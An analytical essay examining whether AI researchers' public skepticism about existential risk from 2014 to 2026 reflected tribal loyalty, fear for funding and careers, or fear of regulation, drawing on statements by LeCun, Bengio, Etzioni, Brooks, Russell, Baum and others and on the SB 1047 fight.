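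There is some direct evidence about LeCun. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, hosted Musk, two of Facebook's top AI researchers and two other executives for dinner at his Palo Alto home on November 19, 2014. The Facebook group tried to convince Musk that he was wrong. Musk did not change his mind and told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," according to LeCun, who was there.

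LeCun apparently took the same side at a private dinner as he did in public, which counts against the idea that he was hiding his worries. This evidence is weak, because his employer was hosting and he could hardly have agreed with Musk without contradicting his host. Metz also does not report which arguments LeCun himself made. But LeCun doubted AI's progress even when there was no danger to play down. Two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in January 2016, he said that a machine that good at Go was unlikely to exist. Facebook's rivalry with Google, which owned DeepMind, could have influenced him, but the simplest explanation is that he underestimated what machines could do.

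Brooks and Etzioni took the same position when they were not speaking to the press. In March 2018 Brooks debated the neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris at an exclusive conference that Amazon organized in Palm Springs. Harris warned that an arms race might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. Brooks replied, "This is something you have made up." Etzioni then took the microphone and, with Brooks urging him on, went on stage and criticized Harris for three minutes. He argued that existing systems were so limited that it made no sense to spend much time worrying about superintelligence. Metz's account comes from a recording.

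This episode suggests that both men were sincere, but it also looks rather tribal, with two AI researchers siding against an outsider. People can sincerely believe what their group believes, and may do so partly because it is their group. Comparing private and public statements can therefore expose people who hide their opinions, but it can't show whether loyalty helped to form those opinions. A better test would be to give researchers the same argument, telling half that it came from Russell and half that it came from Musk. If they were defending their field against outsiders, they should find it more convincing under Russell's name, though some might do so just because they trust his judgment more. Nobody seems to have run such a test in 2014–2017.

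In some respects the two sides were on better terms than one would expect in a tribal conflict. A few weeks after the dinner, Musk phoned LeCun to ask which top AI researchers could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. In January 2017 LeCun, Etzioni, Bostrom and Musk all attended a private meeting that the Future of Life Institute had organized at Asilomar, in California. A moderator there asked each member of a nine-person panel whether superintelligence was possible. They all said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No" as a joke. Nobody on the panel defended AI by claiming that it would fail, though the guests were not a random sample of the field.

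Press coverage could make the sides look further apart than they were. A Popular Science article contrasted Bill Gates with "genuine" AI researchers. Russell noted that the article was based on four people, all of whom had said in their interviews that the long-term safety of AI was an important issue.

Researchers also criticize AI freely when asked. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 of them. Only 3% were most worried about existential risk, which was not among their ten most common concerns, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The 3% excludes anyone who ranked extinction second, and the field has changed a lot since 2017. But the answers suggest that most researchers are willing to call AI dangerous and have other dangers in mind.

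### Luddites and deniers

Skeptics, in turn, questioned the motives of people who warned about AI. Etzioni compared the fear of killer robots to that of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and said that when people don't know how a technology will affect them, "our fearful minds fill in the details." David Kenny, then a vice president at IBM, complained to the US Congress about the "fear-mongering" in the AI debate. In 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse."

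Yampolskiy collected dozens of such descriptions, including "crypto-religious," "pseudoscientific" and "technophobic." Many did not come from AI researchers. Some of the most colorful, such as "AI weenies" and "nerd Apocalypse," came from a web developer. The collection is therefore poor evidence that researchers were defending their field as a group, though it does show how people who raised the subject were talked about.

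Luddism was a bad charge. The Luddites were skilled weavers who protested against machines that replaced their labor. Russell compared the charge to calling nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control the reaction. Metz reported that Musk had also helped found OpenAI in 2015 with the explicit goal of creating superintelligence that would stay under control.

Bostrom's story resembles a religious one in that it has an all-powerful being, a possible end of the world, and a small group of people who see it coming. This may help explain why the idea attracts some people and puts others off. But it is not evidence that the idea is false, because a flood forecast can resemble a Bible story and still be correct.

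Advocates were no more polite. Yampolskiy called people who reject all concern about AI "deniers" and compared the industry to tobacco companies, but he also called skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings." Russell compared the researchers he accused of denialism to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises the passengers that the bus will run out of gas before it gets there. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Alexander praised Russell for treating some of the counterarguments with "the contempt they deserve."

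Russell thought that both sides could become tribal, as had happened with nuclear power and genetically modified food. In such disputes, a supporter of the technology who is too honest about a problem looks like a traitor to other supporters, and an opponent who suggests a way to fix it looks like a traitor to other opponents. The symptoms he listed were mutual distrust, irrational arguments and a refusal to concede reasonable points. Distrust and some bad arguments were easy to find in 2014–2017. It is less clear that people refused to concede reasonable points, since Etzioni apologized to Bostrom and accepted that the danger was worth thinking about in the long term.

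Insults are weak evidence of tribalism, because a researcher who sincerely thinks a warning is absurd may also call it fearmongering. Treating any mention of danger as opposition to AI is stronger evidence. Zuckerberg gave the clearest example when he said, "If you're arguing against AI, then you're arguing against safer cars." Musk was not arguing against AI, and his own company was building self-driving cars. But Zuckerberg ran a technology company and was not an AI researcher. Etzioni made a milder version of the argument when he complained that gloomy predictions "often fail to consider the potential benefits," such as fewer medical errors and car accidents.

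Musk later made much the same argument. After two fatal crashes in which Tesla's self-driving technology was in use, he used an earnings call to criticize reporters for not focusing on the deaths such technology could prevent. People seem to readily stress the benefits of their own technology when it is criticized, even if, like Musk, they have spent years warning about AI.

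## Did researchers fear for their funding and careers?

AI researchers stood to lose funding as well as pride. At least twice, funders had believed inflated promises, lost patience and cut their spending. A 1966 memo from MIT's AI group suggested that researchers could build significant parts of a visual system, including object recognition, in one summer. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill criticized the field so severely that Britain's Science Research Council slashed its support. Companies later spent heavily on expert systems, programs that imitated specialists by following long lists of rules, but the boom collapsed in the late 1980s. According to HackerNoon's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, press concern about AI's lack of progress peaked in 1988.

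People who had lived through an AI winter learned to distrust big claims about AI, including claims about superintelligence. They feared that another round of hype would end in budget cuts, which gave them a motive for doubt that had no bearing on whether the claims were true. The field's history also gave them a reason to doubt the claims themselves. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-maker, examined old AI forecasts because it had encountered the argument that a field with a record of over-hyping itself was probably doing so again.

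### LeCun's warning about hype

LeCun had kept working on neural networks through what MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* called two decades of "apathy and sometimes outright rejection." In 2013, a few months before Facebook hired him, he wrote on Google+ that AI had "died" about four times in five decades. Each time, he wrote, people had made wild claims, "often to impress potential investors or funding agencies," and failed to deliver. He added that this had happened twice to neural networks, in the late 1960s and the mid-1990s.

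Slate later used a shorter version, "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades," in an article criticizing Musk's talk of "demons." Slate Star Codex reprinted part of that article. LeCun wrote the line before *Superintelligence* came out, and he was criticizing start-ups and the reporters who believed them, though in the Slate article it looks like a reply to warnings about AI risk. Marcus (2014) quoted more of the post in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again*, including LeCun's advice that journalists ignore any start-up that claimed "90% accuracy" on some random task, and be even more suspicious if it said its software worked like the human brain.

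Talk of superintelligence could have hurt funding by raising expectations that researchers then failed to meet, which is how the earlier AI winters began. It could also have frightened the public, students and investors away from a technology that worked. Fear had not driven people away from AI in this way before. Lighthill had complained that the machines did too little, and the budget cuts of the 1980s were not made out of fear of a takeover.

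The first danger was real, but it came more from optimists than from Bostrom, who expected human-level AI later than most researchers did. Warning about machines that might arrive in 50 years doesn't commit anyone to a deadline they could miss. Still, a busy researcher reading a headline about killer robots would hardly have distinguished Bostrom's warnings from the optimists' claims. Both gave the public the impression that AI was much more powerful than it was.

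Researchers also continued to dislike hype after the lean years ended. Vanian (2017), in *Beware the Hype of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Michael Jordan, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, saw "way too much hype" during the biggest boom the field had known. Objecting to flattering predictions as well as frightening ones is evidence against tribalism, but not against concern for funding, because anyone who fears another AI winter should object to both.

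LeCun came close to describing this pressure in an interview with IEEE Spectrum's Lee Gomes, excerpted in *Brains, real and metaphorical*. He said that AI had gone through winters "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver." He added that researchers had to sound optimistic without overselling and be honest with their funders and employers as well as the public.

Gomes had noticed that researchers were extremely dismissive of the Singularity, the idea of runaway technological change, in private but much more temperate in public. He asked whether this was because so many powerful people in Silicon Valley believed in it. If so, career pressure was making researchers sound *less* skeptical than they were. This is only indirect evidence about AI risk, because he was asking about the whole Singularity movement, which includes hopes of uploading human minds to computers. But researchers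 who hid their worries to protect their jobs would have sounded more dismissive in public than in private, the opposite of what Gomes noticed.

### Bengio's colleagues and the cost of a false alarm

The best direct evidence that researchers worried about the effects of the warnings is a remark Bengio made to Popular Science in March 2015 about fear-mongering. He was describing "people in my field" as well as himself, and he was a leading scientist with no obvious reason to make his colleagues look defensive.

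The evidence about money is weaker than the rest. The phrase "turning away investors and students" was the magazine's own, and the only consequence it quoted Bengio on directly was violence against researchers. Fear of being attacked is a personal interest, but not a financial one. The magazine, not Bengio, also concluded that the field's most urgent task was its "branding challenge."

Whether this was an improper motive depends on whether the worry came before the doubt. Bengio had technical grounds for thinking superintelligence was far off, and if he was right, frightening people would do harm without any benefit. Similarly, a doctor who has good grounds to think a vaccine is safe may also worry that a false rumor will keep patients away, and the worry doesn't make the medical opinion suspect. Bengio's worry would be improper if it had made him demand stronger evidence for the risk claims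 than for claims that didn't threaten his field.

A little arithmetic separates the two questions. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the harm that an early warning would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm the warning would do if it isn't. Warning people is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If *L* is 99 times *C*, the threshold for speaking out is 1%. Concern about funding can justify raising *C*, and therefore the threshold, but not changing *p*.

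For a danger as large as human extinction, *L* would normally be so much greater than the harm from an AI winter that even a tiny *p* would justify a warning. The skeptics' best reply is that *L* includes only the harm that the warning would prevent. If nobody can do useful safety work until the machines are easier to picture, a warning decades in advance would prevent very little. But that is an argument about safety research, and a researcher who relies on it needs to defend it.

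### Would talk of danger dry up the money?

The most explicit argument about funding came from a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). At an ITIF panel with Russell on June 30, 2015, the foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, agreed that work on safety precautions should begin immediately. But he warned that too many doomsday scenarios could "dry up funds for research" or create a backlash (ITIF, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, 2015). When ITIF gave its Luddite Award to AI "alarmists" in January 2016, it repeated that panic could discourage public and private investment (ITIF, 2016).

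Atkinson was not an AI researcher, so his words can't show what motivated LeCun or Bengio. Manuela Veloso, an AI researcher on the same panel, took nearly the opposite view of funding. She thought the benefits of most technologies outweigh their risks, and she saw the risks as a reason to spend more on research that would build protections into future AI.

In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), Russell and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who was president of the Future of Life Institute, accused Atkinson of suggesting that researchers should hide dangers to humanity "rather than incur any risk of reduced funding." They pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate intensified. They also thought silence could backfire, because an accident that reduced public confidence might slow research. Their example was the "Flash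 Crash," a sudden stock-market plunge associated with automated trading. Dafoe and Russell later used Chernobyl to make a similar point about silence.

The investment figures show that the feared collapse didn't happen, but some people may still have sincerely feared it. Investment might also have grown faster without the warnings. But the boom was already visible when Bengio spoke, and investors were still putting money into AI after hearing Musk compare it to nuclear weapons. In January 2015, Popular Science counted as many as 170 AI start-ups and reported that Google had paid $400 million for DeepMind the year before.

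### Doubt with a purpose

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, distinguished two kinds of skepticism about superintelligence. Intellectual skepticism aims to understand the question better, while politicized skepticism is doubt expressed in public to achieve something else. The classic case of the second kind is the tobacco industry's campaign to make the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. Baum considered whether AI companies might one day resist regulation in the same way. Yampolskiy later used the distinction in his survey of the skeptics' arguments.

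Baum defines politicized skepticism by the speaker's motive, so a sincere statement can qualify. A researcher who believes superintelligence is impossible, and says so mainly to reassure a nervous investor, is expressing politicized skepticism. Baum recognized that one statement can be meant both to express a sincere view and to serve another aim.

Selman shows how hard it is to separate concern about public opinion from technical judgment. He told Popular Science that the January 2015 open letter was meant partly to calm the hysteria that journalists were creating, and that he and his colleagues were trying to show the press that a takeover by superintelligent machines was "not that big of a worry for us." He was trying to manage public opinion, but he also made his technical argument about complexity and scaling, and he was willing for "a few people" to study the problem. Someone interested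 only in public relations would not have needed the argument and would have had little use for the study.

Baum found only hints that doubt about superintelligence had become politicized. The skeptics weren't running advertising campaigns and mostly weren't attacking scholars who disagreed with them, though he treated Etzioni's quotation about Bostrom and Trump as an exception. Perhaps the most significant hint, in his view, was that academics played down hype to protect AI's reputation and funding. His evidence was mostly the field's history. He also cited a 2018 text by the skeptic Bentley, who urged readers to marvel at the skill of AI specialists instead of fearing AI. The text shows pride in the profession but not why Bentley doubted superintelligence.

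Baum also noted that researchers have less reason to fear losing funding during a boom. In 2018 AI's value was obvious, its researchers easily found jobs, and the boom rested largely on real achievements. He expected this fear to persist mainly among people old enough to have seen earlier booms collapse. The best-known skeptics were senior, which is consistent with his explanation, but they may also have been skeptical because they had seen earlier predictions fail. Russell, whose textbook first appeared in 1995, was old enough to remember the same AI winter and reached a different conclusion.

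### Salaries and stock options

Yampolskiy made the career argument most directly. In *AI Risk Skepticism* he wrote that AI developers stood to lose their salaries, reputation, funding, prestige, stock options and future opportunities if they accepted that their product might be unsafe. He cited the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that people have trouble understanding something if their pay depends on not understanding it. He thought any ethics panel would flag the conflict of interest.

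Yampolskiy was right about the conflict of interest. Hospitals and journals ask people to declare such interests because they can distort judgment without anyone noticing. But an interest shows only that distortion is possible. Yampolskiy didn't name any skeptic whose salary had shaped their opinion, and in most of his passage on the subject he reasoned from how people in the tobacco and oil industries behaved.

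The comparison with tobacco also fails because a tobacco executive can avoid the harm by not smoking, while an AI researcher would not be spared from human extinction. Yampolskiy acknowledged that he was biased, since he would benefit if safety research flourished, but added that as a human being he would also benefit from not being exterminated. The skeptics shared that second interest, so the career argument works only if a salary now influences people more than a later danger to themselves and their children. That is quite possible, especially if the danger seems remote, but then its apparent remoteness explains much of why they dismissed it.

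Yampolskiy did offer one piece of firsthand evidence. In 2016 he and Federico Pistono published a paper on how someone might create a malevolent AI. He reported that some senior researchers contacted them, worried about how such a publication might affect the development and funding of AI research. We would expect this worry if the career argument were right, and the researchers expressed it in private, where they had less need to choose their words.

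Yampolskiy's report is still thin, since he did not say who the researchers were, how many there were, or whether they thought the paper was wrong. They were also reacting to an unusual paper about building malevolent machines, and someone who took AI risk very seriously might have objected to it. A researcher who asks others not to discuss a danger because the discussion could hurt funding isn't necessarily denying that the danger exists.

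The same is true of two objections in his list. One is that talking about AI risk may cost the field its funding and bring on another AI winter, so it is better to keep quiet. The other is a fear that important AI researchers will be angry and retaliate. These objections could explain why a young researcher said nothing, but not why LeCun and Ng, who had little to fear from anyone senior to them, publicly dismissed the warnings. LeCun did not ask for silence either. He told an interviewer that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, "we still need to think about it."

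When the Future of Life Institute hosted about 70 researchers in Puerto Rico in January 2015, it invited no reporters and would not release a full guest list, Popular Science reported. It wanted the guests to speak candidly without worrying about attribution. The organizers evidently thought that being quoted on AI risk could be awkward, but guests who worried about the risk and guests who didn't could both have had reason to avoid headlines.

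### The same stakes, different opinions

If careers drove the dismissals, people with large commercial stakes should have dismissed the risk more often than people without them. Some of the best-known names can be sorted this way:

| Main position in 2014–2015 | Took the risk seriously | Played it down |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI work at a company | Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind) | LeCun (Facebook), Ng (Baidu) |
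| Professor | Russell, McAllester, Sutton | Bengio, Selman, Littman |

The researchers with the most to lose were not the most dismissive, as they should have been if fear for funding and careers explained the dismissals. DeepMind's three founders had as much to lose as anyone, but all three signed the open letter, and they made Google agree to set up an AI ethics board as a condition of joining the company, according to Slate Star Codex. Signing carried little risk, since skeptics signed too, but asking a buyer for an ethics board during a sale worth hundreds of millions of dollars could have cost them money. Many professors with no company laboratory to protect were dismissive.

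LeCun's history also counts against the career argument. He spent two decades on a method that most of the field had rejected, and someone who chose his opinions to suit his prospects would not have done that.

Baum cited a broader survey of 45 projects trying to build general AI, some of them at large companies such as Google and Microsoft. Only two dismissed concerns about the risks. If researchers dismissed the risks to protect their careers, we would expect more dismissal from these people, who had the most direct stake in general AI. But some of the other 43 projects may have said nothing on the subject, and people who think general AI is possible have already rejected one of the main reasons to doubt the risks.

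The table includes only people who were famous or outspoken enough for journalists and bloggers to quote, and a few different choices could change its balance. Professors also had interests, since they needed grants and students, and many could hope for a well-paid job at Google or Facebook. The comparison is good evidence against the crude claim that company salaries produced the doubt, and weaker evidence against the idea that the whole field had an interest in playing down the danger. But an interest that Russell and Bengio shared can't explain why they disagreed. A better test would compare anonymous survey answers from researchers with and without company shares.

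### Money on the other side

From 2015, funding was also available to researchers who took the risk seriously. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Wars* (2015) listed Musk's $10 million for safety research, $15 million for a new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the launch of OpenAI with $1 billion. The $1 billion was a pledge, and only part of it would go to safety work, because OpenAI also planned to build AI.

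Musk's gift was about a fortieth of what Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind, but it mattered more to university researchers than its size suggests because they could apply for grants from it. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, noted that Russell and Veloso had both received money from the Future of Life Institute.

If Sinclair's remark applies to people paid to build AI, it also applies to people paid to study its risks. The grants could have influenced who entered the field later and which problems they found convincing. They can't explain Russell's original warnings, which he published in 2014, before Musk announced the money, and Veloso did not become an alarmist after receiving a grant.

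By 2026 LeCun was making the conflict-of-interest argument himself, against companies that emphasized the danger. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he told people not to listen to AI chief executives who describe each new model as more powerful than the last and potentially world-ending, because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell." Advocates had earlier accused AI developers of the opposite, playing down the danger for money. Both accusations can be true of different people, but a financial motive that could lead to either claim is weak evidence of why any particular person made one. LeCun also had products to sell by then, as executive chairman of the AI company AMI Labs.

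## Did researchers fear regulation?

AI researchers could also lose some of their freedom to build what they liked. If machines might one day escape human control, governments would have an obvious reason to license research, delay new systems or ban some of them. Some advocates suspected that skeptics played down the danger to avoid such rules.

As with funding, a researcher's opposition to regulation could be a cause of their doubt or a result of it. Someone who already thinks the danger is imaginary will naturally oppose laws against it, so a quotation from a skeptic who opposes regulation is weak evidence for the accusation that dislike of rules produced the doubt. It is more useful to know whether skeptics also opposed rules unrelated to superintelligence, and whether they became more dismissive once a law was likely.

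### Musk's speech to the governors

On July 15, 2017, Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization," according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He said governments usually set up a regulator only after many bad things have happened, which would be too late with AI. He found regulation "irksome," but thought nobody would want to abolish the Federal Aviation Administration and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners. He also argued that a company that slows down to make its AI safe may lose to one that doesn't, so a regulator has to make all of them pause together.

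This is a good argument for a regulator if the danger is real, but Musk did not explain what the regulator would check before letting anyone continue. CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reported that when the governors of Colorado and Arizona pressed him for specifics, he answered that government should first understand the technology better. According to GeekWire's *Elon Musk at NGA meeting*, he wanted a federal agency to start gaining that "insight" immediately. He had thus made both a modest proposal, for an agency to study AI, and a drastic one, for the power to halt everyone's work.

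Brooks objected that Musk's demand for regulation had no content. In an interview excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again*, he said that a rule either changes something in the world or applies to nothing, and asked, "what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" He suggested, partly in earnest, talking about regulation of self-driving Teslas instead. Three times in three weeks, he said, the road signs near his home had left him to choose between waiting six hours and driving the wrong way down a one-way street. Somebody would have to decide whether a self-driving car may drive the wrong way in that situation, and whether a 14-year-old passenger may order it to. He expected "a whole set of regulations" on such questions.

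Brooks was therefore objecting to a vague rule, not to rules in general. His question is a strong reply to the proposed compulsory pause, since a regulator can't judge when to end a pause without a test of safety. It is a weaker reply to the proposed agency that would study AI first, because studying AI is one way to find out which behavior needs to change.

Two executives who spoke at the same MIT event as Brooks were less specific. Gil Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, complained that people were needlessly stoking fears of a dystopian future. Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics said, "We will always be in charge of our technology," Axios reported. Both worked for companies that might have faced new rules, so they fit the accusation better than Brooks does, but a sentence or two from each is very little evidence.

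Subbarao Kambhampati, the president of AAAI, agreed that Musk was being "needlessly alarmist." In Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*, he recommended a 2016 Obama administration report that discussed how government could regulate AI. He thought the report left out superintelligence because the worry was not valid. This inference is weak, since officials might also leave out a subject that seems distant. But Kambhampati probably would not have recommended the report if he had feared regulation.

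Etzioni was the harshest of the skeptics that week and came closest to opposing regulation as such. He told Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, that "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming." He wanted better public education instead of a new regulator.

Among the other people Scharping asked, views on the danger did not always match views on regulation. Walsh called Musk alarmist but agreed with him that government should start regulating AI now. Walsh wanted rules for "the stupid AI we have today," including biased algorithms and autonomous weapons, and hoped to see giants such as Google and Facebook broken up within twenty years. Martin Ford, who writes about automation and is not an AI researcher, thought Musk's concerns were legitimate, if distant, but opposed immediate regulation because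 the United States was competing with China. Anyone who mainly wanted to avoid regulation could have argued as Ford did, without denying the danger.

### Rules that skeptics supported

Within two months Etzioni had proposed some regulations of his own. In Etzioni (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the New York Times, he offered three rules as a starting point for discussion, while noting that he did not share Musk's view of AI. Design World listed them:

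- An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator.
- It must disclose that it is not human.
- It may not keep or reveal confidential information without explicit approval from the source.

The third rule could have been expensive for technology companies. Etzioni's examples of what it might cover were Amazon's smart speaker, which hears conversations in people's homes, and housecleaning robots, which map the homes they clean. The proposal makes it hard to believe that he opposed all regulation. However, none of the three rules would have slowed research, so he might still have feared rules that would.

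Oren Etzioni was open about his fear of regulation. In the summer of 2017, he and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, published *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, arguing against restrictions on AI development as a whole. They wrote that machines have no goals of their own, that driverless cars would not unite to march on Washington, and that research was under way in too many countries to control easily. Their "most important" point was that restrictions would probably have very high human and economic costs, because AI already helped doctors detect cancer and helped prevent plane crashes.

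The drawbacks of a restriction are a legitimate reason to oppose it, and the Etzionis mostly separated them from the question of whether the danger is real. They called runaway machine intelligence "too speculative" to justify controls "at this time," which is a judgment about how much evidence a policy with such drawbacks needs. They also supported a pause in developing autonomous weapons and thought an international ban on fully autonomous weapons was worth exploring. Their argument that machines lack goals is weak, for the reason Bostrom gave, but they didn't need it to oppose a general slowdown.

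The AI100 panel, to which Brooks and Etzioni both belonged, had reached similar conclusions in 2016. The Etzionis quoted its consensus that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, since AI "isn't any one thing" and the risks differ by use. In *Guidelines for the Future*, the panel said that pressure for tougher regulation was inevitable, and its response could be read as fear of regulation. It warned that "scare-mongering" could turn people against useful technologies, and that rules which stifled innovation or drove it abroad would be counterproductive.

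The panel also wanted some regulation to work well. It cited a study of privacy law in five countries, which found that detailed rules in Spain and France had encouraged companies to do the minimum needed to avoid fines. Companies in the United States and Germany took more responsibility, under broader goals backed by transparency requirements and real enforcement. AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future* called for more technical experts in government, partly because badly trained officials might simply believe what industry told them. The panel thought it inadvisable to leave the use of common software components unregulated where lives depended on them. It also reported that Google, Facebook and Amazon had lobbied to keep the government from classing them as critical infrastructure, which a panel acting for those companies would probably not have highlighted.

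One member, the law scholar Calo, had gone further in 2014, when he published a case for a federal robotics commission. In 2017 he dismissed talk of an AI apocalypse.

### The Luddite Award

Some people objected to the warnings because of what politicians might do. When ITIF announced its Luddite Award, Atkinson complained that doomsday scenarios spook "policymakers and the public." The AI "alarmists" had won with 27% of a month-long public vote on ten nominees chosen by the think tank.

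The other nominees suggest how ITIF viewed regulation. Six of the ten were governments or public agencies, such as states that limited automatic license-plate readers. Another was the campaign to ban "killer robots." Many leading AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 letter calling for such a ban, so by ITIF's standard they were Luddites too. ITIF is not an organization of researchers. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, on a blog of the main professional society for computing, called the award "dumb."

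### The tobacco comparison

From the 1950s, the cigarette companies in Baum's comparison only had to argue that governments should not regulate until scientists had settled whether smoking was safe. Companies later used the same strategy to resist rules on acid rain and global warming.

Baum thought the tobacco industry's tactic of casting doubt on the science could work even better for AI. Scientists can count cancers among smokers, but superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so there are no disasters to count and companies could call the science unsettled for a very long time. The people who know most about the technology also build it, which Baum compared to leaving the study of tobacco and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.

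He presented all this mainly as a possibility. In the cases he had studied, companies used the strategy when rules threatened their profits, and in 2018 it was not clear how profitable general AI would be. Most of the skeptics he reviewed seemed to have no industry ties. He was more suspicious of technology executives such as Zuckerberg, whose company was already under pressure over fake news, but he acknowledged that the link to regulation might be conjecture.

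Baum pointed out that ExxonMobil's own scientists had confirmed the science of climate change while the company publicly cast doubt on it. This is the most damaging part of the comparison, but he had no similar case of an AI company denying a danger that its own researchers had confirmed. He did foresee that AI companies might instead talk about the danger to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment.

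### California's bill

In 2014–2017 nobody was close to passing a law against dangerous general AI, so skeptics had little to gain by lying about it. They had more to gain by 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that applied to AI models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required safety tests (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). It would also have required a way to shut a system down and allowed the state's attorney general to sue in extreme cases (Marcus, *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29 after intense lobbying by the technology industry.

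Ng and LeCun opposed the bill, and both said openly that rules could do harm. In TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), Ng wrote that it would force companies to hire "armies of lawyers" and would discourage people from releasing free, open-source models. He mainly argued that governments should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, he wrote, and its maker can't control which. He welcomed a Senate bill against pornographic deepfakes and action against fake product reviews. According to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, LeCun thought fears of an existential threat were premature and potentially harmful to open research.

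Ng's comparison is convincing for most harms that people do with AI, but much less so for misalignment, because a motor has no reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. The comparison works for misalignment only if that danger isn't real, which Ng assumed. After the veto he wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that regulation should rest on "science, not science-fiction," and accused the bill's supporters of using stories about superintelligence to advance their agendas.

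Ng and LeCun both had interests at stake, since Ng ran an investment fund for AI companies and LeCun's employer, Meta, gave away open models. But they had dismissed the danger about nine years earlier, when there was no such bill to defeat, and Ng's preference for regulating uses of AI matched the position the AI100 panel took in 2016. If fear of regulation had produced their doubt, one would expect them to have been less doubtful when regulation was remote. That fear could still have hardened their views later, and Marcus noticed that opponents took "the gloves" off once it seemed a law could pass.

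Baum was writing mainly about companies, and the case against them is stronger. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, accused AI's leading industrialists of saying they wanted regulation until someone tried to regulate them. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* found that opponents had made false claims about the bill, including about which developers it covered, but also that some disagreements were genuine and an earlier draft had real problems. This is closer to what Baum had predicted, although industrialists who asked for regulation were not denying that AI could be dangerous.

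Bengio, who had once played down the danger, supported the bill. In Fortune (2024), he called it "a positive and reasonable step" and argued that companies expecting such large profits could not be relied on to put safety first. He had become much more worried about AI before he supported rules, as one would expect if beliefs about the danger shape opinions about regulation. Musk also backed the bill, Fortune (2024) reported, although he now owned an AI company.

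### Regulatory capture

Opponents of regulation now make a similar accusation against people who warn about AI. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits of leading AI companies and give the government power to block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture." He meant that big companies were asking for rules that they could afford and smaller competitors could not. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he had described the alarm about AI as a political ploy in September.

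The economics behind the charge are sound. If complying with a law cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Ng had made a similar complaint in 2024, writing that some companies with proprietary models had lobbied for rules to cripple their free competitors.

But Amodei's plan also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Unlike a fixed cost, which a rich company can easily absorb, the wait would mainly slow the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic, and give their competitors time to catch up. An exemption for small developers would be a better test of Sacks's accusation. A company that wanted the rules for safety could accept an exemption for models too weak to be dangerous, while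 one that wanted to keep out competitors would have a reason to resist it.

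## What did the doubters say as AI improved?

The years after 2017 can help test the rival explanations for researchers' doubt. It should have weakened as AI systems improved if it was caused by their unreliability, but strengthened as people made more money from AI if it was caused by financial interest. Both changes happened at the same time, so doubt that stayed the same could mean that the two effects cancelled out. People who changed their minds are more informative, especially if they have explained what they used to think.

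### Bengio's account of his own mistake

Bengio gives the fullest explanation in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay. He had worked in AI since 1986, and for most of that time he saw his research as a pure pursuit of knowledge. He thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away." The systems in his laboratory were "so incompetent relative to humans" that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.

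Human-level AI seemed far off to Bengio, and he expected society to gain a great deal from AI well before any danger arrived. He also expected human-level machines to work quite differently from existing ones, which would make it hard to design safety measures in advance. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, an imagined skeptic asks whether anyone could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers, and Bengio replies, "I used to think exactly like this."

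People who have changed their minds can misremember what they used to believe. In the FAQ, Bengio gave his old estimate as 20 to 100 years, much shorter than "decades to centuries." But he told reporters in 2015 and 2016 that machines were far from human abilities, so he did not invent that reason afterward.

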